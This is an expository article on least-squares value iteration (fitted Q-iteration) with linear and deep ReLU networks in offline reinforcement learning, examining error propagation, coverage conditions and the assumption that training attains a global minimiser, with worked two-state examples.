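# Least-squares value iteration with deep networks in offline reinforcement learning: statistical guarantees and the attainable-minimiser assumption

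## Offline reinforcement learning as a sequence of regressions

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes the state of a system, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the new state, aiming to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying any actions itself. It uses this record, usually produced by a different decision rule, to estimate how well a new rule would perform or to find a good new rule. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the uses. In these settings, real people are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of people are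 hard to obtain.

Least-squares value iteration (LSVI) approaches this problem with ordinary regression. It fits a function to the data, uses that function to build new regression targets, and repeats the process. When the regression model is a deep neural network, the best-known bounds on how much data the method needs assume that every fit is a global minimiser of the training loss over all networks in the chosen class. Training a network is a non-convex problem, and ordinary practice includes no way to certify that training has reached a global minimum.

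### Values and Bellman operators

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, a reward r between 0 and 1 for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, which depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. With a discount factor γ in [0, 1), a reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times an immediate one.

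The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when an agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q⋆(s,a) is the largest such value over all policies. An agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally without a model of the system by picking the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state.

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), no Q-value can exceed H = 1/(1−γ). H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. For γ = 0.99, H is 100, and rewards after step 500 add less than 1% of H.

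The value of a state-action pair equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The Bellman operators turn that relation into a map on functions. For any function f of state and action,

(T^π f)(s,a) = E[r] + γ E[f(s′,a′)], where s′ follows P(·|s,a) and a′ follows π(·|s′),

(T⋆ f)(s,a) = E[r] + γ E[max over a′ of f(s′,a′)], where s′ follows P(·|s,a).

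Q^π is the fixed point of T^π, and Q⋆ is the fixed point of T⋆. Both operators are contractions, meaning that if f and g differ by at most c everywhere, their images differ by at most γc. This holds because the rewards cancel when one image is subtracted from the other, leaving γ times an average of differences. For T^π these are differences between f and g, and for T⋆ they are differences between the maxima of f and g over actions, which are also at most c.

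The operator therefore has only one fixed point. Value iteration applies the operator repeatedly to any starting function, and after K applications the distance to the fixed point is at most γᴷ times the initial distance. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 applications.

### The dataset and the two tasks

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown in the offline setting. The learner has only a dataset of n transitions (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, s′ᵢ), each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Theorists usually make the simplifying assumption that the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) are independent draws from one distribution μ, although real logs come as trajectories whose neighbouring transitions depend on each other.

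Policy evaluation means estimating the value V^π of a given policy π, which is the average of Q^π over starting states and the actions π takes there. Its error is the absolute difference between the estimate and V^π. Policy learning means finding a near-optimal policy, and its error is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Researchers often call these tasks off-policy evaluation and off-policy learning.

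A more direct way to evaluate a policy is to reweight whole logged trajectories by how likely the new policy was to produce them. Jiang and Xie show that the number of trajectories this needs grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the system has a single state. For example, if the logged actions were chosen by coin flip between two options and the new policy is deterministic, only about one logged trajectory in a million agrees with the new policy over 20 steps, and that trajectory gets a weight of about a million. Estimating Q-functions avoids this problem because it pools data from different trajectories that pass through the same state to estimate what follows.

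### The algorithm

Suppose we want to estimate T⋆Qₖ₋₁ from a known function Qₖ₋₁, without knowing P. For each transition in the dataset, rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ,a) is a noisy observation of (T⋆Qₖ₋₁)(sᵢ,aᵢ), because s′ᵢ is one random draw of the next state. Least-squares regression estimates a conditional mean from noisy observations, so regressing these values on the pairs (sᵢ,aᵢ) gives an estimate of T⋆Qₖ₋₁.

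LSVI takes as input the dataset, a function class F (the functions the regression may return), a number of iterations K and, for evaluation, the policy π.

1. Choose a starting function Q₀ in F.
2. For k = 1, …, K, build targets by line 3 or line 4, then fit by line 5.
3. For evaluation, set yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Σₐ π(a|s′ᵢ) Qₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ,a) for every i.
4. For learning, set yᵢ = rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ,a) for every i.
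5. Let Qₖ be a function f in F that minimises the training loss (1/n) Σᵢ (f(sᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ)².
6. After the last iteration, return for evaluation the average of the final function over starting states and the actions of π. For learning, return the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest value in each state.

The same procedure goes by several names. The workshop paper *Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls it LSVI for both tasks. The longer journal version, *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (2022), calls the same algorithm fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced the name fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) for the evaluation version and pointed out that it differs from FQI only in the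 target. They use costs instead of rewards, so their formulas have a minimum where line 4 has a maximum.

Each iteration can use a separate part of the dataset (data splitting) or all of it (data reuse). Reuse gives each regression more data, but Qₖ₋₁ then depends on the same transitions that supply the next targets, so the mean of yᵢ at a given state-action pair is no longer exactly the Bellman image of Qₖ₋₁ there. This complicates the proofs considerably.

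### Two iterations by hand

This example has two states, A and B, two actions, stay and go, and γ = 0.8, so H = 5. The dataset has five transitions. F contains every function on the four state-action pairs, so a fitted function is a table with four entries, and the minimiser in line 5 sets each entry to the mean of the targets at that pair. The iteration starts from Q₀ = 0. The policy to evaluate takes each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

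| State, action | Reward | Next state | Target, iteration 1 | Target, iteration 2 (learning) | Target, iteration 2 (evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | A | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| A, go | 0 | B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, go | 0 | A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| B, stay | 1 | B | 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| B, go | 0 | A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

In the first iteration the targets are the rewards, so Q₁ is 0.2 for staying in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for going from either state. A greedy policy would therefore stay in A. In the second iteration, the transition from A to B gets the target 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, because the best value in B is 1. The other attempt to go from A ended back in A, where the best value is 0.2, so its target is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The mean of the two targets, 0.48, is the new value of going from A. Staying in A has value 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the greedy policy now goes.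 Evaluation differs from learning only in that it uses the average value of the two actions in the next state (0.1 in A, 0.5 in B) instead of the larger value. After the second iteration, it gives 0.28 for staying in A and 0.24 for going.

If the learning version continues, the table converges to 2.87 for staying and 3.33 for going in A, and to 5 for staying and 2.67 for going in B. These are the exact optimal values of an MDP whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies, with "go" leading from A to B half the time. Jiang and Xie note that, in general, when F contains all functions, the fitted-Q method amounts to estimating the MDP from counts and solving it.

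Without the last row, no target constrains the entry for going from B, so the loss is the same whether that entry is 0 or 10, and both tables are global minimisers. With the second table, the maximum in line 4 would select the 10 and pass it into the target of every transition that ends in B.

### From regression trees to neural networks

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2003), in *Iteratively Extending Time Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, first described the procedure as a general recipe for any regression method. They interpreted Qₖ as an approximation of the best reward achievable over k steps, so each regression extends the horizon by one step. They tested the procedure with ensembles of regression trees on a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible. The policy learned from 100 episodes of random driving, which contained 5,930 transitions and a single arrival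 at the top, took two steps more than the minimum of 19, and the policy learned from 300 episodes matched the minimum.

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) introduced the name "fitted Q iteration" in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. They credited fitted value iteration to Gordon and its kernel-based form to Ormoneit and Sen. They also proved that the sequence of functions converges when each fit is a weighted average of the targets, with weights that stay the same across iterations, as in nearest-neighbour methods. This result does not cover neural networks, whose fits are not weighted averages of this kind.

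Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, used a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each for the regression step. Earlier neural methods updated the network after each new transition, and Riedmiller objected that a weight change meant for one state also altered the values of others. Fitting all the recorded transitions at once kept the old data in each update. On a pole-balancing task, the method learned a fully successful policy in 23 of 50 runs from 50 random episodes of about six steps each, and in all 50 runs from 200 episodes.

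In the 2003 paper, the regression step is an exact minimisation over a hypothesis space. The 2005 algorithm uses whatever function the regression method returns, and Riedmiller trained the network for several passes through the data until it had learned the patterns. The later theory of deep LSVI uses exact minimisation again.

### What a guarantee requires

The sample complexity of a method is the number of transitions that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a simple task, estimating the mean of independent numbers between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), or about 18,400 numbers for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Halving the error takes four times the data when sample complexity scales as ε⁻², and sixteen times when it scales as ε⁻⁴. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains that an upper bound is a guarantee for one algorithm on every problem that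 meets the stated conditions, while a lower bound means that with less data any algorithm fails on at least one of those problems.

The conditions concern the function class and the dataset. Realizability means the true value function (Q^π for evaluation, Q⋆ for learning) lies in F. The four-entry table above satisfies it for any MDP with two states and two actions. A class of constant functions violates it in the example because the optimal values are all different.

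Realizability would largely suffice for a single regression. LSVI needs more, because the target of the k-th regression is the Bellman image of Qₖ₋₁, which can be quite different from Q⋆. Bellman completeness is the condition that the Bellman operator maps every function in F to a function that F contains or approximates well. A class whose only member is Q⋆ is complete, because the operator leaves Q⋆ unchanged. Adding the zero function to that class breaks completeness in the example, since the image of zero is the expected reward, which is neither zero nor Q⋆. Che and Jiang and Xie both draw attention to this oddity. A richer class may violate the assumption more than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary regression it can only bring the best fit closer to the target.

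The concentrability coefficient κ measures how well the dataset covers the state-action pairs that policies can visit. It is the smallest number such that, at any time step and under any policy, the probability of visiting a pair (s,a) is at most κ times its probability μ(s,a) in the data. For example, suppose there is one kind of patient and one decision, and the clinic prescribed a certain drug 5% of the time. A policy that always prescribes the drug visits that pair 20 times as often as it appears in the data, so κ = 20. If the clinic never prescribed the drug, κ is infinite, as with the deleted row.

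Even a finite κ can be too large to be useful. Jiang and Xie describe a branching tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own end point. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million end points, and for each one some policy reaches it with certainty, so κ is at least a million however the dataset spreads its observations. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no algorithm, including LSVI, can learn sample-efficiently without a limit on concentrability. Evaluation is less demanding because the dataset only has to cover the visits of the policy being evaluated.

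### Sources of error and the attainable minimiser

Even under favourable conditions, the output of LSVI differs from the true value function. Some of the difference is statistical error from having finitely many samples. Going from A might lead to B with probability 0.7, but the estimate from two observations is 0.5. Some is approximation error, the distance from the regression target to the best function in F. A class that forced both actions in A to share one value would fit 0.44 to the second-round targets, where the unrestricted table has 0.36 and 0.48. Stopping after K iterations also leaves an error of order γᴷ. In the example, this error is still large after two rounds, when an entry that converges to 5 has a value of 1.8.

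The remaining source of error is optimisation. The optimisation gap η is the amount by which the training loss of the fitted function exceeds the minimum over the class. Suppose the solver in the second round returned 0.34 instead of the minimiser's 0.48 for "go" in A. The training loss would rise from 0.041 to 0.049, so η would be about 0.008, and the greedy policy would go back to staying in A. The minimum loss is above zero because the two observations of "go" disagree, so someone who sees a loss of 0.049 cannot tell how much of it is noise in the data and how much is η unless they can compute the minimum by other means.

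Each regression adds statistical error, approximation error and η, which carry over into the next regression. The way these errors accumulate is easiest to derive for linear classes. Textbook accounts often leave out η. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three terms for fitted methods: the decay γᴷ, approximation and estimation. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) studies problems where each action is an entire curve, such as a robot's trajectory, so even finding the best action is hard. Its bound includes solver error in that policy search, but the paper relies on separate optimisation conditions for the neural-network regression.

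In the workshop paper, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues write that the non-convex problem can be "highly involved", and that gradient descent is the dominant method for it and reaches a global minimum under certain structural assumptions. They say their own interest is in statistics, and they "assume that a global minimizer at line 1 is attainable". (Line 1 of their printed pseudo-code is the initialisation, but they plainly mean the regression at line 5.) They call this an oracle assumption, where an oracle is a black box that solves a subproblem perfectly, and cite half a dozen earlier papers that also make it. The journal version assumes "access to the minimizer" and lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

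Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the class of networks and the training method. A linear model satisfies it because the training loss is a convex quadratic, and solving one system of linear equations gives a global minimiser. For a network, the loss is non-convex in the weights, so training can stop at a function whose η is positive and unknown, and a theorem about the exact minimiser may not apply to that function.

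## Linear function classes, where the minimiser has a formula

For a linear function class, ordinary algebra gives the global minimiser of every regression in LSVI. The analyst first picks p features, which are functions of state and action. The class contains every weighted sum f(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw, where φ(s,a) is the vector of feature values and w is a vector of p weights. In a clinic, the features might be a constant, the dose and the patient's blood pressure. The four-entry table of the two-state example is also a linear class, with p = 4. It has one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 at the others.

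Most analyses add a small penalty on large weights, known as a ridge penalty. Writing φᵢ for φ(sᵢ,aᵢ), the k-th regression then minimises Σᵢ (φᵢᵀw − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

wₖ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ, where Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

For λ > 0 the objective is strictly convex and Λ is invertible, so there is exactly one minimiser. With the four indicator features, the formula divides the sum of the targets at each pair by the number of visits to that pair plus λ. A pair without data therefore gets the value 0. With λ = 0, any value at such a pair minimises the loss, which was the problem when the row was deleted.

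The linear case also makes the optimisation gap η easy to check. A linear function's training loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the average squared difference between that function and the minimiser over the data. In the earlier example, a solver returned 0.34 instead of 0.48 at a pair that supplied two of the five transitions, so η = (2/5) × 0.14² ≈ 0.008. The ridge penalty causes a small gap of this kind, which one can compute by solving the system again with λ = 0.

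For policy evaluation, the whole iteration becomes linear. Let φ^π(s′) be the average of φ(s′,a) over the actions that π takes in s′. The target is then rᵢ + γφ^π(s′ᵢ)ᵀwₖ₋₁, and the formula turns into

wₖ = R̂ + γM̂wₖ₋₁, where R̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ and M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢφ^π(s′ᵢ)ᵀ.

With data reuse, R̂ and M̂ are the same in every round, so the program computes them once and then no longer uses the individual transitions. For policy learning, the program has to recompute the maximum over actions in each round, but Λ does not change.

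### Linear MDPs and Bellman completeness

An exact minimiser is of little use if the regression target lies far outside the class. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume a linear MDP, which rules this out. The expected reward in a linear MDP is φ(s,a)ᵀθ for some unknown vector θ, and the transition probabilities are P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s′) for some unknown vector-valued function ψ. For example, if the features are non-negative and sum to 1, every state-action pair is a mixture of p hidden types, each with its own distribution over next states.

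Substituting the definition into the Bellman operator shows what this buys. For any function f,

(T⋆f)(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ + γ Σ over s′ of φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s′) maxₐ′ f(s′,a′) = φ(s,a)ᵀ[θ + γ Σ over s′ of ψ(s′) maxₐ′ f(s′,a′)].

The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a new weight vector, and the image of f is linear in the features. The same calculation works for T^π, with an average over actions in place of the maximum. Bellman completeness therefore holds in a stronger form than LSVI needs, because f need not be linear. Q^π is its own image under T^π, so it is linear for every policy π. Jiang and Xie note that statistical analyses usually cap the size of w, and a Bellman update can push the weights over the cap, so the theorems also need bounds on the sizes of φ, ψ and θ.

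This is a strong assumption about the environment because it requires the entire transition law to factor through the features, whereas realizability requires only one function to be linear in them. Indicator features satisfy the assumption in any finite MDP, but then p equals the number of state-action pairs and the features allow no generalisation between them.

### How one-step errors add up

The next derivation applies to any function class. Let eₖ = Qₖ − T^πQₖ₋₁ be the error of the k-th regression, whatever its cause, and let (P^πf)(s,a) be the expected value of f at the next state and action under π. Since Q^π = T^πQ^π and the rewards cancel,

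Q_K − Q^π = e_K + T^πQ_{K−1} − T^πQ^π = e_K + γP^π(Q_{K−1} − Q^π).

The last bracket has the same form as the left-hand side with K − 1 in place of K. Applying the step K times gives

Q_K − Q^π = Σ from t=0 to K−1 of γᵗ(P^π)ᵗe_{K−t} + γᴷ(P^π)ᴷ(Q₀ − Q^π).

The final regression enters at full weight and the one t rounds earlier at weight γᵗ, so errors in early rounds fade. To get the error of the value estimate, average both sides over starting states and the first actions of π. Let dₜ be the distribution of the state-action pair that π visits at step t. Then

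V̂ − V^π = Σ from t=0 to K−1 of γᵗ E_{dₜ}[e_{K−t}] + γᴷ E_{d_K}[Q₀ − Q^π].

This is still an exact identity, but it has a practical problem. It averages the errors over the pairs that π visits, while regression controls them over the data distribution μ, through the root-mean-square error ‖e‖_μ = √E_μ[e²]. The concentrability coefficient κ links the two, because dₜ(s,a) ≤ κμ(s,a) at every pair:

|E_{dₜ}[e]| ≤ √E_{dₜ}[e²] ≤ √(κ E_μ[e²]) = √κ ‖e‖_μ.

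If every regression satisfies ‖eₖ‖_μ ≤ ε₁, and Q₀ and Q^π both lie between 0 and H, summing the geometric series gives

|V̂ − V^π| ≤ √κ ε₁/(1−γ) + γᴷ/(1−γ).

So the error grows linearly with the effective horizon, in contrast to the exponential cost of reweighting whole trajectories.

The two-state example shows how loose the bound can be. If the observed frequencies are the true MDP, γ = 0.8, and the policy chooses each action half the time, its value is 1 from state A and 1.5 from state B. Suppose every regression overshoots by 0.1 at "stay in B" and is exact elsewhere. This state-action pair makes up a fifth of the data, so ε₁ = √(0.2 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.045. Starting from A, the policy makes 0.625 discounted visits to the pair, so after many iterations the estimate is too high by 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.0625.

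The bound gives 0.35, nearly six times the real error. Here κ is 2.5, because the policy begins with "stay in A" half the time and that pair makes up a fifth of the data, and √2.5 × 0.045 × 5 ≈ 0.35. The bound is larger than the real error because it must hold even when the errors fall where they do the most damage. If the same overshoot occurred at "stay in A", which the policy visits more often, the real error would be 0.19. Stopping after 20 iterations from Q₀ = 0 would lower the estimate by about another 0.014.

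### Why a greedy policy costs another factor of the horizon

Policy learning uses the fitted function to choose actions, and a ranking mistake can recur at every step. Suppose Q_K is within b of Q⋆ everywhere. The greedy policy chooses an action a over the optimal action a⋆ only if Q_K(s,a) ≥ Q_K(s,a⋆), so Q⋆(s,a) is at most 2b below Q⋆(s,a⋆). The policy can lose up to 2b at each step, for a discounted total of at most 2b/(1−γ). If each regression is accurate to within ε everywhere, the same unrolling as before gives b of order ε/(1−γ), so the greedy policy's loss is of order 2ε/(1−γ)².

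In the two-state example, Q⋆ in state A is 3.33 for going and 2.87 for staying. A policy that wrongly stays in A loses 0.47 at the first decision. It repeats this mistake at every later step, so its total value is 1 instead of 3.33. The total loss of 2.33 is 1/(1−γ) = 5 times the loss at the first decision.

Bounding the error on average over the data, rather than everywhere, is harder because the maximum in T⋆ is not linear, so the errors cannot be unrolled through one fixed P^π. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) bounds the error between two linear recursions, an upper one that follows the optimal policy and a lower one that follows the greedy policies of successive iterations. The data then have to cover the state-action pairs that arbitrary sequences of policies can reach, which is why learning needs a κ that holds for all policies.

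Jamieson's *Fitted Q-Iteration*, lecture notes for a University of Washington course, states the resulting bound as 2√κ ε₁/(1−γ)² + 2γᴷH/(1−γ). For a finite, Bellman-complete class with |F| members, the sample complexity is then of order κH⁶ ln|F|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Using the same regression bound in the evaluation formula gives κH⁴ ln|F|/ε². At H = 100, the learning guarantee therefore requires about 10,000 times as much data as the evaluation guarantee.

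Part of this loss comes from iterating. Jiang and Xie show that the greedy policy of a function f has a loss of order ε/(1−γ) when f is within ε of T⋆f. But LSVI only makes each Qₖ close to T⋆Qₖ₋₁, and consecutive functions can differ by order ε/(1−γ).

### Duan and Wang's bounds for linear evaluation

In ordinary linear regression with p features and targets between 0 and H, the one-step error is of order H√(p/n). Substituting this into the evaluation bound gives an error of order √κ H²√(p/n), or a sample complexity of κH⁴p/ε². Nguyen-Tang and colleagues list this rate for the linear case and cite *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020), but that paper proves a sharper result.

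Duan and Wang study how to evaluate a fixed policy from independent logged episodes when the policy that produced them is unknown. They assume that the linear class contains the expected reward and is closed under P^π, which together imply Bellman completeness for T^π. Their main theorems are for episodes of fixed length, and this section describes their extension to discounted rewards.

They first show that LSVI, which runs regressions one after another, is equivalent to a plug-in method, which estimates a model of the environment and computes the policy's value inside it. The vector R̂ is the estimated reward model, and the matrix M̂ is the estimated transition model, which predicts the average next feature vector, φ^π(s′), from the current one. In the discounted case, one can skip the iterations and solve w = (I − γM̂)⁻¹R̂ directly. Some of the implied transition "probabilities" can be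 negative, but the equivalence still holds.

The equivalence also helps with data reuse. Because every round uses the same M̂, the total error splits into a part that is linear in the estimation error M̂ − M, where M is the true matrix, and a remainder of higher-order terms. In the linear part, the noise multiplies the true value function, which does not depend on the data, so standard concentration inequalities apply. The remainder could grow exponentially with the number of steps, but it stays small once the error in M̂ is below about 1/H. This requires on the order of pH³ transitions, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how well conditioned the features are.

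Above that sample size, the dominant term of the error is at most

H² √m √(ln(12/δ)/(2n)), where m = νᵀΣ⁻¹ν.

Here ν is the average feature vector along the policy's path, with later steps discounted, and Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ] is the (uncentred) covariance matrix of the features in the data. The mismatch between the policy and the data is measured by m, the largest value of the ratio (average of f under the policy)² / (average of f² under the data) over functions f in the class. The number of features p no longer appears separately in this term. In the linear part of the error, a mistake in the weights of a one-step regression affects the value estimate only through its inner product with ν, so mistakes orthogonal to ν affect only the remainder.

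With indicator features, m is the sum of d^π(s,a)²/μ(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where d^π(s,a) is the discounted share of time the policy spends at (s,a). m cannot exceed κ, and in the two-state example m is 1.21 and κ is 2.5. With δ = 0.05, it still takes about 33,000 transitions for the dominant term to fall to 0.25, or 5% of the maximum value, which is a lot for a problem with four state-action pairs.

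The difference between m and κ can be much larger when the features generalise. Suppose a clinic gave doses of 1 and 2 units equally often and the new policy gives 3. The data contain no doses of 3, so κ is infinite. If the features are a constant and the dose, Σ has rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), ν is (1, 3), and m is 10. If the true relationship is a straight line, a line fitted to the outcomes at doses 1 and 2 predicts the outcome at dose 3, though with more noise.

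Duan and Wang also prove a lower bound of the same form. It applies when the logging policy has some minimum chance of moving from any state to high-value states, and some minimum chance of moving to low-value ones. For a large enough dataset, every estimator has an error of at least a constant times H²√(m/n), with probability at least 1/6, on some MDP close to the given one. The proof shifts a little transition probability from low-value to high-value states, in the feature direction where this changes the policy's value most for a given effect on the data. The original and shifted MDPs produce datasets that are hard to tell apart, although the policy's value differs between them.

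In their two-state example, the policy being evaluated has feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the logging policy has (z, 1−z) and (1−z, z). The mismatch is m = 1 + 1/(2z−1)², which equals 5 at z = 0.75 and 101 at z = 0.55. At z = 0.5 the logged features are identical in both states, so no amount of data can distinguish the two states.

So for linear evaluation under completeness, LSVI is close to optimal, and m is the right measure of coverage up to constant and logarithmic factors. The same paper gives a confidence interval computable from the data alone, even when the transitions come from a single long trajectory.

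### When the class is not complete

Most function classes are not exactly complete. In the lecture slides *Offline RL with function approximation*, Wang (2021) distinguishes two effects of the regression step. Regression averages out the noise in the targets, and it projects the Bellman image onto the class F, replacing that image with the closest function in F. The projection changes nothing in a linear MDP, but in general it adds an approximation error in every round, even with unlimited data.

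Munos and Szepesvári measure the worst such error by the inherent Bellman error,

d(T⋆F, F) = sup over g in F of [inf over f in F of ‖f − T⋆g‖_μ].

The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from the class to the Bellman image of any function in it. Regression usually uses the distance to a fixed set of smooth functions instead. They argue that this is inadequate here, because in known counterexamples the iterates diverge even though a linear class represents the optimal value function exactly. The inherent Bellman error is infinite in those examples.

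Their setting is more generous than an offline dataset. They assume a simulator that can draw next states from any state and action, and they fit functions of the state alone. With enough samples, the loss of the final greedy policy is, with high probability, at most

2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · d(T⋆F, F) + ε,

where C is a relative of κ that averages coverage over future steps, with discounting, instead of taking the worst step. The first term does not shrink with more data, and its multiplier is large. At γ = 0.99 and C = 1 it is 19,800, so an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198, although no policy can lose more than 100. For the term to fall below 1, the class has to match its own Bellman images to within about 0.00005.

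Munos and Szepesvári use smoothness to justify assuming that a class is this well matched to an unknown environment. If the rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state, the Bellman image of any bounded function is smooth, even if the function itself is not. A class that approximates all functions of that smoothness then has a small inherent Bellman error, and enlarging the class along with the sample drives the error to zero. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues object that the inherent Bellman error "could be uncontrollable in practice" when a theorem leaves it as an unexplained term, and their own analysis relies on a smoothness condition instead.

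The 2008 theorem formally covers multi-layer neural networks too. But it defines each iterate as the best fit in the class, and the paper assumes "for the sake of simplicity" that a best fit exists. It does not analyse how a training algorithm would find one. Finding the best fit can be difficult even with linear classes. The consistency proof clips the fitted functions at a maximum to keep values bounded, and the paper notes that least squares over clipped linear functions is computationally challenging. It suggests fitting first and clipping afterwards.

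### What networks have to replace

The expansion of Q_K − Q^π and the change of measure apply unchanged to networks, because they use only the linearity of expectations. But the minimiser no longer has a closed form, because a network's training loss is non-convex in its weights. A theorem about networks must therefore either assume that training attains the minimiser or analyse the algorithm that trains the weights.

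Deep networks also have no fixed covariance matrix Σ, since a network learns its features during training and may learn different ones in each round. Coverage therefore has to be measured by κ or by a ratio taken over the whole network class. There is also no single matrix M̂ to separate the noise from the earlier fits. A proof can instead split the data, or reuse it and control the regression error for all targets that the class could generate.

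For linear classes, the one-step error is of order H√(p/n), where p is the number of parameters. For deep networks, the error depends instead on a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given precision. Limiting the number and size of a network's non-zero weights limits the covering number. But approximating a smooth target more closely takes more weights, so the class has to grow with n, and the one-step error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

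## Sparse ReLU networks with fresh data at every iteration

Applying the general error bound to deep networks requires a rate for the one-step regression error and a reason to expect that networks can approximate the regression targets. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide both for networks with few non-zero weights in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, which some later papers cite as Yang et al. (2019). The analysis starts from the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015 and tested on Atari games.

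### From DQN to fitted Q-iteration

A DQN agent acts while it learns, storing its transitions in a replay memory that held a million transitions in the original experiments. It draws small random batches from this memory and adjusts the weights θ of a network Q_θ by gradient descent on the squared error between the network's predictions and the targets r + γ maxₐ Q_θ⁻(s′,a). A second network, the target network, has weights θ⁻. The agent copies θ into θ⁻ after a set number of steps and keeps θ⁻ fixed between copies.

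Fan and colleagues simplify DQN's replay memory and target network. A random batch from a very large memory resembles independent draws, so they replace the memory with independent draws from a fixed distribution μ. They also assume that the target network stays fixed long enough for training to reach the minimum of the loss. Q_θ is then the least-squares fit to targets built from the previous network. If the network class contains T⋆Q_θ⁻, the fit with unlimited data is exactly T⋆Q_θ⁻, which is one step of value iteration. This procedure is Riedmiller's neural FQI, or LSVI with networks. The reduction leaves out exploration and assumes complete minimisation, whereas DQN takes a limited number of gradient steps.

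A short calculation shows why the targets should come from a separate, fixed network. If θ⁻ = θ, the expected loss is

E[L(θ)] = ‖Q_θ − T⋆Q_θ‖²_μ + E[Var(y | s,a)].

The first term is the mean-squared Bellman error, which is zero at Q⋆. The second is the noise in the targets, which depends on θ because y contains Q_θ(s′,a). Minimising the sum therefore favours functions that take similar values at all the states a given action can lead to. If the targets use a fixed θ⁻ instead, the variance doesn't depend on θ, so minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising ‖Q_θ − T⋆Q_θ⁻‖²_μ.

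In the two-state example this bias is large enough to change the policy. At Q⋆ the Bellman error is zero, but the two attempts to go from A have targets of 4 and 2.67, so the average loss is 0.18. The table that minimises the loss with θ⁻ = θ has a loss of 0.06. Its values are 2.88 for staying and 2.40 for going in A, and 3.12 for staying and 2.31 for going in B, so its greedy policy wrongly stays in A. The difference between the best values in A and B (really 3.33 and 5) is too small in this table because that difference makes the targets noisy. Q-learning without a target network usually treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient, so it does not minimise this loss either.

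### Each step as an ordinary regression

The algorithm that Fan and colleagues analyse draws n new transitions at every iteration. Qₖ₋₁ depends only on earlier batches, so it is a fixed function relative to the new batch. The mean of yᵢ at a state-action pair (s,a) is therefore exactly (T⋆Qₖ₋₁)(s,a), and the noise ξᵢ = yᵢ − (T⋆Qₖ₋₁)(sᵢ,aᵢ) is bounded and has mean zero. This is the standard setting of nonparametric regression, which assumes only that the unknown function has some form of smoothness.

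An offline learner cannot draw new transitions, but it can split a dataset of N transitions evenly across K iterations, so that each iteration uses N/K fresh transitions. Fan and colleagues write that an earlier analysis by Antos and colleagues would let them extend the result to a dataset reused at every iteration, but they do not do so.

### The network class and the target functions

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(u, 0), applied to every hidden unit. The sparse ReLU network class contains all networks of a given depth and given widths in which no weight or shift exceeds 1 in absolute value, at most s weights and shifts in total are non-zero, and the output never exceeds the largest possible value, which is H when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The Q-function uses one such network for each action, with the state as input. *Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application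 to Mobile Health* (2023), a later study of neural Q-learning for high-dimensional health data, uses the same kind of class.

The maximum number of non-zero weights, s, has the same role here as the number of features, p, had for linear classes. Fan and colleagues argue that sparsity reduces accuracy only slightly, citing dropout (which switches off random units during training) and the finding that dense networks contain sparse subnetworks that train equally well. Neither is a method for minimising the loss over all networks with at most s non-zero weights.

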